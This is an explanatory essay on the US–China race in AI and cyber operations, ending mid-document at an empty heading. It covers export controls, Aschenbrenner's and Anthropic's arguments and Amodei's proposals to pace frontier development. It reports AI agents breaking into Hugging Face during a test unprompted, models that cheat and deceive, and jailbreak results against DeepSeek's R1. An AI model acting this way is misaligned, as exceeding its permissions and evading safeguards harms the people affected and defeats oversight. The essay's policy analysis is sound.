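# The US–China race in AI and cyber: whether one side can slow down, and what racing does to safety

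## What the two sides are competing for

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat strength in it as a matter of national security. American companies build most of the strongest AI systems, with Chinese companies close behind. The two countries also compete in cyber operations, which involve breaking into computer networks to spy, steal or sabotage, and keeping others from doing so. AI now does part of that work. Officials, executives and scholars disagree about whether this is a race, whether the United States and its allies could slow down without China doing the same, and how the competition affects the care developers take over safety.

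### Arms races and security dilemmas

Scholars of international relations use the term "arms race" more narrowly than headline writers, who apply it to almost any contest over AI. Michael Wallace defined it in 1979 as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, driven by their rivalry rather than domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and shape their foreign and defence policies around each other. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 20 to 25. The naval building contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a standard example.

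Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, applied Wallace's test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He found that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and interdependence but fail the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is now old, but in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre gives a share of only about 1 per cent. In the same interview, he describes the rivalry as an "adoption competition" over which organisations can learn to use the technology well.

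He thinks "security dilemma" is the better term. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the best-known version of the idea, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, the first state sees their response as a threat, and it arms further. This can happen even if no state wants a war. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains that the severity of the problem depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell a rival's offensive weapons from its defensive ones.

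Jervis modelled the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other side gains little, mutual restraint brings large benefits, mutual rivalry does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Most arguments about slowing AI are about one of these factors, such as how much China would gain if the United States held back, or how bad the outcome would be if neither did. Scharre notes Glaser's view that a state sometimes does best by arming even though its rival will arm in reply.

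Both concepts were developed to describe competition over weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Companies lead the competition, mostly with private money and for civilian customers. The larger prize may be economic strength, which would then bring military power. Scharre's precedent is the industrial revolution. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, while China's fell from roughly a third to 6 per cent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

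A country that forgoes a better general-purpose model gives up more than one that forgoes a missile, because it also loses whatever the model would have done for its hospitals and software firms. General-purpose models also blur the distinction between offence and defence that Jervis cared about. A missile silo can be recognised from outside, but a data centre looks the same whether the model in it designs drugs or plans network intrusions, and often one model can do both.

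The race also has no agreed finish line. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) reports that the White House compared the contest to the space race when it launched its AI plan that year, but the space race had a definite goal, landing on the moon. The think tank CEPA, in *AI and Arms Races*, asks what would count as being ahead and how better AI would turn into national power. Some people in Washington do believe there is a finish line. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces Biden-era policy partly to the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would gain irreversible dominance. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

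### How developers build a frontier model

The competition centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In the first stage of training, the developer has the network predict each next fragment in trillions of words of text and computer code, and adjusts the parameters after each error to make later predictions slightly better. Later stages train it to follow instructions, solve problems with checkable answers, and refuse certain requests.

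Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that training and running these models takes. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for the first stage is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of text fragments. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments therefore needs about $10^{26}$ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip in wide use since 2023, manages about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so a run of this size would keep 100,000 of them busy for about a month. A developer with 10,000 would wait more than nine months. Compute matters after training too, because every working copy of a model occupies chips and because researchers need spare ones to try out ideas.

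China is short of it. By Epoch AI's estimates, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the largest stood near $2 \times 10^{25}$. Compute-poor developers often stretch their chips with "mixture of experts" designs, in which only a small part of a very large network works on any given input. ($N$ in the formula then counts only the active part.)

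American policy has concentrated on chips because they don't cross borders as easily as text and algorithms, and because only a handful of firms can make the best ones. The export controls discussed here are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Distillation offers a partial way round these limits. A developer sends many questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. The developer doesn't need the other model's parameters, and uses far less compute than it would to reach the same skill from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is over firms that break a competitor's terms of service by distilling its model.

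An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't the same as open source, because the training data and training code stay private. Most of China's leading developers publish their weights, while their main American competitors mostly keep theirs private and sell access through websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that businesses like open weights because they give them control over data, deployment and running costs. But anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

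### Where AI meets cyber operations

Many network intrusions start from a programming mistake that lets an outsider do something the programmer never intended. Frontier models can now find these flaws, which takes patient reading of code, and exploit them, which usually means writing more code. A defender can use the same skill to find and repair a flaw first, so here again attack and defence are hard to tell apart. According to Rodriguez's summary, Scharre expects cyber operations to adopt AI faster than any other kind of warfare because they take place in the digital environment where AI itself operates, already run at machine speed, and avoid the logistics that slow physical fighting.

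The models are also worth stealing. Developers spend enormous sums on chips and staff to train one, but an intruder who reaches the right server can copy the finished file at almost no cost, without needing the chips used to train it.

Beijing also has security concerns about AI. Explaining a plan to control China's AI exports in October 2026, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited the risk that hostile groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

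### From the 2017 plan to the dispute over slowing down

China's State Council, its cabinet, released a national AI plan in July 2017, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set three goals: to match the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips, and called for AI development that is safe, reliable and controllable.

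Five years later the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced licence requirements for certain advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and items bound for Chinese supercomputers (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The bureau would by default deny licences for Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at the 14- or 16-nanometre level or finer. It also restricted Americans from supporting such Chinese factories without a licence, and extended its rules to some goods made outside the United States.

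The official reasons for the rules were concerns about weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous systems and human rights abuses. But at a briefing the following week, the bureau said the rules also fitted a broader approach, which National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had set out in September, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Arnold & Porter, *US Government Expands Export Controls*, 2022). Washington has since alternately tightened and loosened the controls. In December 2025, President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China on condition that the US government took a 25 per cent cut.

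In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems step by step. On tests of mathematics and programming it came close to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, and American technology shares fell sharply. Critics of export controls cited R1 as evidence for their view because a firm with restricted access to chips had nearly caught up. Supporters also claimed it as evidence, recalling that DeepSeek's founder had named the chip embargo as his main problem.

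The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, the administration wanted less regulation at home, wider export controls against adversaries, and complete packages of American AI technology for allies that joined an American-led alliance.

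On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. The essay started a public dispute over whether American developers could risk slowing down.

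China meanwhile moved to guard its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk lists the thresholds for large models: $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on any of several measures. The draft exempts API access and weights that are already public, and the Commerce Ministry promised streamlined licensing for open-source technology. Public comment ran to 15 November. How much the final rules would discourage Chinese firms from publishing their next models depends on how officials grant licences.

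### The allies

American chip controls would be much less effective without other countries' cooperation. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply other equipment and materials that chipmakers cannot easily replace. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions in 2023. Taiwan, a US partner without a formal defence treaty, is home to TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the high-speed memory that those chips need.

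The United States' closest partners in cyber operations are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intercepted communications and other intelligence with it under the Five Eyes arrangement. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, sometimes before release.

"Restraint by the United States and its allies" therefore covers different acts. The Dutch government can withhold chipmaking machines and the British government can report dangers, but American companies and the US government decide how fast American frontier models are developed.

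### Three claims

The arguments for and against racing draw on several claims that people often treat as one, though each could be true without the others.

Both governments write as if a race for strategic advantage is already under way. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) denies that it is, and *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School, 2026) objects that the race metaphor presents a broad source of economic growth as a zero-sum contest.

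A separate claim is that unilateral restraint could shift the balance towards China. Unilateral restraint here means that the United States and its allies slow, limit or give up a capability without a matching commitment from China. The size of the shift would depend on how large the American lead is and how much Chinese progress comes from following American work. To the extent that China relies on following that work, its progress would also slow if the United States slowed down.

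The remaining claim is that racing lowers safety investment. This is the money, staff, compute and time that a developer spends on making models safe and secure instead of more capable. Scharre rejects the arms-race label but takes this danger seriously. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. That pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the example is better evidence about how haste affects safety than about how racing does.

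## The case for staying ahead, and the dispute over slowing down

People who believe that unilateral restraint would help China draw opposite conclusions from it. President Trump and his officials conclude that the United States must not slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepted much of the same reasoning but concluded that American developers should slow down, provided they stay in front. Both sides start from premises that run roughly like this:

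1. Advanced AI will be a main source of military and economic power.
2. A lead in AI may compound, because better models and more compute help to build the next models.
3. An authoritarian state would use superior AI to repress people at home and coerce other countries.
4. China would not stop if the United States did.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early, full statement of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published online in 2024. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes the case more recently and sketches two possible states of the rivalry in 2028. The two works argue for some of their premises but confidently assert others with little argument.

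### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at intellectual work. He expects that once AI systems can do research, billions of them will work around the clock as scientists and engineers and make a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He puts the technological gap between the two armies at 20 to 30 years. If AI compresses decades of research into a few years, a country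 that reaches superintelligence one to three years before its rival could have a lead of the same size.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle, because a state that can destroy your cities in reply is hard to coerce. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would remove that protection and so give its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles before launch, and cheap mass-produced interceptors would stop any that were launched. He adds that if AI research speeds up sharply, a lead of only months might be enough, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

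The Gulf War shows that equipment decades ahead of the enemy's can decide a conventional war. But the coalition had spent years manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them, and faster research doesn't by itself shorten that work. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would run the factories too, though he grants that unknown frictions could slow things down. His claim about nuclear weapons is weaker. He describes ways an attacker might disarm a nuclear power but doesn't estimate how reliable each would have to be, and an attacker who missed a single submarine could still lose several cities.

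Anthropic makes a smaller claim, expecting a continuing contest for advantage rather than a finish line after which one side has won for good. Its military evidence is also more current, since the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles and support cyber attacks. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new capability of this kind "in weeks, not years". Its example is its own Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find software flaws and chain them together. On this argument, had a Chinese developer built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had prepared. Deployment that fast is plausible for hacking, where the weapon is software, but drone swarms also need drones and trained units.

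Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, was more cautious in Senate testimony, saying that American military and economic leadership "may turn on" winning at the frontier. This claim doesn't depend on AI making submarines visible or letting a country win a war in 100 hours. It supports trying to stay ahead, but it doesn't make every month of lead critical.

### Why a lead might grow, and why it hasn't grown much

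Anthropic argues that a lead in AI compounds. A developer with more compute can run more experiments, and so finds more ways to get better results from the same chips. As models take over part of the research, a better model also speeds up the development of its successor. Anthropic argues that a lead compounds politically too, because a commanding lead attracts allies, customers and scientists, who then help extend it.

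The record so far only partly fits this. By Anthropic's account, Chinese developers have far less compute yet trail by several months. The company attributes this to smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and the distillation of American models, and infers that the gap would widen if Washington closed these routes. That may be right, but it also means that a lead compounds only if the leader can keep rivals from using its chips and copying its models.

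Aschenbrenner had made the same point about theft. He judged security at American developers in 2024 to be so poor that China could steal their main algorithms, or the weights of a model that does AI research. With those weights, China would start its own period of rapid AI self-improvement from the same point as the American developer, and might move through it faster if it took fewer precautions.

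The two works disagree about chips. Aschenbrenner thought China's 7-nanometre chips would be good enough. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and noted that China builds power stations much faster than the United States does. Anthropic, writing two years later, treats chips as China's main weakness. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts the total processing power of Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic considers export controls the best tool for preserving the lead, while Aschenbrenner thought they helped but that better security at the laboratories mattered more.

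### What an authoritarian state would do with it

Anthropic's best argument is about how authoritarian governments could use AI to repress their own people. These governments have always needed many people to watch, arrest and punish others, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do much of the watching and sorting without them. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have already combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that human staff couldn't manage. Aschenbrenner goes further, arguing that a ruler whose police and soldiers are obedient machines no longer has to fear a coup, and so might never lose power. He argues that nobody, including the United States, knows what the right values are, so the world should keep political systems that can discover and correct their mistakes.

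The claim that China would use a lead in AI to coerce other countries has less support. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and relies on its record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. He offered this as a conviction, and it isn't obvious how it applies to an open-weight model that an American company downloads and retrains. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would let China dominate a country with its own factories, energy and allies.

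The argument about concentrated power also applies beyond Beijing. Aschenbrenner expects that whoever holds superintelligence will be terribly tempted to use it. Amodei seems to share the concern. The Decoder describes an essay he published in June 2026 as presenting the state as both a legitimate protector and a potential tool of AI-powered tyranny.

### Why China would not stop

Aschenbrenner reasons that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear an accident will also see how much power is at stake. An agreement to hold back would then be unstable, because either side could gain an overwhelming advantage by secretly resuming development. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few hundred more would have gained either side little. He compares an agreement on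 superintelligence to one that took both countries down to zero warheads, where secretly building even a few would give one side a decisive advantage.

This argument depends on the earlier claim that a few months can be decisive. If they can't, a side that cheats by secretly restarting gains much less, and an agreement becomes easier to keep.

China's public statements fit the premise. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Beijing rejected any suggestion of a slowdown in September 2026, though it also updated its AI safety framework that month. But Beijing was responding to a proposal from a rival whose supporters were also calling for tighter chip controls, so its statements are weak evidence of what China would do if American developers actually slowed down.

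### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028 and describes it as a country of geniuses in a data centre. In its first scenario, the United States has stopped most chip smuggling, restricted Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match one released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Defenders use that time to repair their networks, most of the world relies on American AI, and the United States has the leverage to bring China into safety talks.

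In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because its government has pushed harder for their use in the economy and the army. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because their prices are low. Chinese military hackers have gained access to still more infrastructure abroad, and the democracies get no security benefit from having invented the technology first.

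Anthropic also prefers the wide lead for safety reasons. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to make rules. It adds that Chinese developers currently take fewer precautions, as only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common technique for evading safeguards was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence that the Chinese models were easier to misuse, but they don't show that a closer race would make American companies careless.

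American developers keep going at full speed in both scenarios. The outcome depends entirely on what the US government does about chips, distillation and exports. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked American developers to slow down.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump told reporters at a golf tournament in Ireland that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* also quotes him as saying in the same remarks that "we can put guardrails". He soon took a harder line. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that new guardrails could make the country lose its lead. In a phone call broadcast at a conference,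 he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the fears were a hoax.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI relations with China, made a fuller case for staying ahead to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he said it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", called distillation a polite word for stealing, and wanted to keep advanced chips from other countries. He also warned against letting the large developers write the rules. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

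Others in Washington were less definite. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies had a responsibility to make their products safe and the White House should probably summon them. He was putting the duty on companies instead of new law, which is different from arguing that a slowdown would hand China the lead. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called Amodei's suggestions "actually pretty sensible" and thought giving outside observers access to models could set an example for the private sector.

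The administration's policy is also more mixed than the slogan. It opposes a general slowdown but will hold back particular American models. An executive order of June 2026 let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, in line with the AI Action Plan's preference for light regulation. That same month, The Straits Times reports, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law because it had no AI safety law to use.

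Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 16 September that Washington was open to discussing shared risks with Beijing. By 10 November, Bessent was describing a dialogue in which the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he presents these plans as a way to manage competition and does not suggest that either side would slow down.

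Others have supplied the parts of a more serious argument than Trump's slogan. David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts, in a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If his estimate is right, the United States could not slow down for long without losing its lead.

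Uncertainty about timing strengthens the argument that the safe course is to keep the whole lead. If AI does begin to accelerate its own development, a one-month delay just before that happens could matter more than a one-year delay earlier on, and nobody can know the date in advance. Governments are also bad at controlling the speed of research. A law meant to delay American developers by three months might delay them by ten, and Congress would probably be slow to repeal it.

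Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. China already leads in the second, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would eliminate Qwen's American competitors, because inspection, tests before release and the power to withdraw a model all depend on a company keeping control of what it has built.

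On this view, each company should be as careful as it thinks right, but the government shouldn't slow them all down at once. Sacks wrote that he supported Anthropic's decision to be responsible if its unreleased models were frightening enough, but told it to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Companies also have a legal reason to be careful, because they face lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

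### Spending part of the lead

Aschenbrenner also gave an early version of the opposing view. He wanted a wide lead partly so that the United States could "cash in" some of it when safety required, for instance by delaying six months in the middle of a rapid burst of AI self-improvement, or by moving a large share of compute from making models stronger to making them safe. He thought a two-year lead would leave room for this, but that with a two-month lead Americans would almost certainly race through the burst without slowing down. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous uses.

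Amodei now wants to start slowing down. He had earlier dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. His September essay gives two reasons for the change. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, he writes, progress has sped up drastically because AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, which in its full form would need no human involvement. The second is an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test in which they hadn't been told to do so. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

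He also explains what developers would do with the time. When a well-known open letter called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system behaves. Today's models cheat and deceive in ways that people can study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

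The plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
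- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, so this step needs government help. Amodei thinks regulation of every American frontier company would work best, because it would also bind the unwilling, but he wants voluntary standards in the meantime.
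- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) divides the last step into four levels, from easy to hard: a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests for acute risks and a global standards body; a possible speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a broad limit on the pace of AI development. Amodei would accept an agreement only if each side could verify it thoroughly, or if it covered so little that cheating would not give either side an overwhelming military advantage. He considers the broad limit by far the hardest because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

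He attaches conditions about China to the whole plan. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants no sales of advanced AI chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, action against unauthorised distillation, and a lead for the democracies "as large as possible". He would also restrict chipmaking equipment and remote use of data centres, and have developers guard their model weights against theft. According to Kumari, he believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He thinks that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pass them, which he regards as a serious danger to national security.

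Amodei hopes for a year or two of extra time, but his company, Anthropic, put the American lead in May at "at least several months". If every month of American delay let China catch up by a month, developers would use up the lead well before they had gained a year. The plan therefore works only if the controls widen the lead to something like the 12 to 24 months of Anthropic's favourable scenario, China agrees to limits, or Chinese progress slows when American progress does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese progress would slow too, because Chinese developers gain much of their speed by following American work.

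In November came the sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for American legislation with "at least" five elements:

1. requirements to assess the risks of models;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators, now as a legal duty;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing of the frontier in general.

The first two extend a kind of regulation that Anthropic has supported for years. The speed limit and general pacing go further because the government would restrict how fast a company may improve its models, even if nobody has found a fault in them. Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. His version of the international step combines talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". He also announced voluntary actions by Anthropic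 in line with the principles.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. The complaint matters because using up a lead to gain time for safety work is worthwhile only if developers know how to make AI safer in that time. Amodei does name areas of work, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but listing them does not show that a year would be enough.

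### Where rival executives agreed

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the September essay within a day or so. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman, who was the most specific, as saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would bring in outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to. His reasons were the dangers of losing human control and of concentrating power in one person or company.

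Letting evaluators in is the easiest of the three steps, since a company can do it without slowing down. Hassett liked this step, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the administration and leading AI companies signed in late September, recommended something similar. The main dispute between Amodei and the administration is therefore over binding limits on speed. An executive who endorses an essay calling for such limits commits to little until someone proposes a specific figure.

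### Objections and replies

The administration's side first objects that the plan contradicts itself. As The New Indian Express points out, it asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Amodei can reply that the lead would still grow if export controls and better security slowed China more than pacing slowed America. That is coherent, but developers would begin pacing at once, whereas chip controls take years to have their full effect, and the plan is most vulnerable in between.

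Critics including Sacks and Bessent also accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that large companies can afford inspectors and audits while new ones can't, so the rules would protect Anthropic from competition. Trump instead asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. These objections are hard to hold together, since the same rules can't both ruin the big companies and entrench them. The New Indian Express prefers the capture theory and cites the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

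Amodei could answer that he wants limits on frontier companies, which would leave a small firm well behind the frontier largely free. But that doesn't help a newcomer that wants to reach the frontier by publishing its weights. Here the two sides' aims conflict, because Bessent wants more open models so that a few companies don't dominate, while Anthropic worries about attackers using them.

One company slowing down by itself, as Sacks advises worried companies to do, does little if its competitors take its customers and build the same thing a few months later. Amodei wants regulation because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. Lawsuits are an imperfect substitute because they come after the damage, and a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

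Amodei's side objects to full speed, arguing that a lead is worth nothing if the leader loses control of what it builds. Aschenbrenner warned that narrowly winning a tight race might be only a pyrrhic victory. Trump denies the danger ("The robots are not going to be taking over the world"), and Huang calls the risks overblown. Hassett gave a better reply, calling safety a "solvable problem" on which companies were already making progress. If he is right, developers can solve it without slowing down. The July incident is some evidence against him because it happened at one of the world's best-resourced developers, but it doesn't prove that a general slowdown is the remedy.

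Amodei's supporters can also say that the administration isn't guarding the lead very closely. It has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, has held off from tougher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia, and has not imposed sanctions for distillation. The defence is that China can retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully", because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in precision-guided missiles and many other products, and because American data centres depend on Chinese components. This is a reasonable explanation, but it implies that other interests can sometimes justify giving up part of the lead. If the administration accepts that to protect its supply of rare earths, it needs a reason for refusing to do the same for safety.

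### Who stands to gain

Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and The New Indian Express puts the expected value at more than $2 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company was ahead of OpenAI at the time of the essay and was telling investors that it saw a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader benefits from rules that slow the whole field. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product from imitators, and chip controls would weaken its Chinese competitors. The American Conservative alleges that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has ties to people at Anthropic, and reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission.

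The other side has at least as much at stake. Huang's company sells chips, and developers would need fewer of them if they slowed down. It also wants to sell in China. Sacks is a technology investor. Altman and Musk had money at stake too, but it's less clear which outcome would benefit them, since a slowdown would restrain their own companies as well as the competitor ahead of them.

These interests are a reason to check everyone's claims, but they don't determine which claims are true. Karpf thinks the present unregulated race is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and objects mainly to letting the industry police itself. If self-interest is the problem with a slowdown run by companies, elected officials could write the rules instead, but in September 2026 they showed little sign of doing so. The House went into recess on the 17th, five days after Amodei's essay, and was not due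 back until after the 3 November elections.

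## The case that the race is misdescribed or self-defeating

Trump and Amodei disagree about speed, but both assume that China is competing for the same enormous prize. Their critics dispute different parts of this. Some say that China wants something else from AI, or that no country can win permanently. Others say that race talk serves the people who spread it and pushes China into racing, or that the winner would lose control of what it had built. The critics also disagree about policy. Some want lighter regulation than Amodei does, while others would imprison people for building a superintelligence.

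### What China is trying to build

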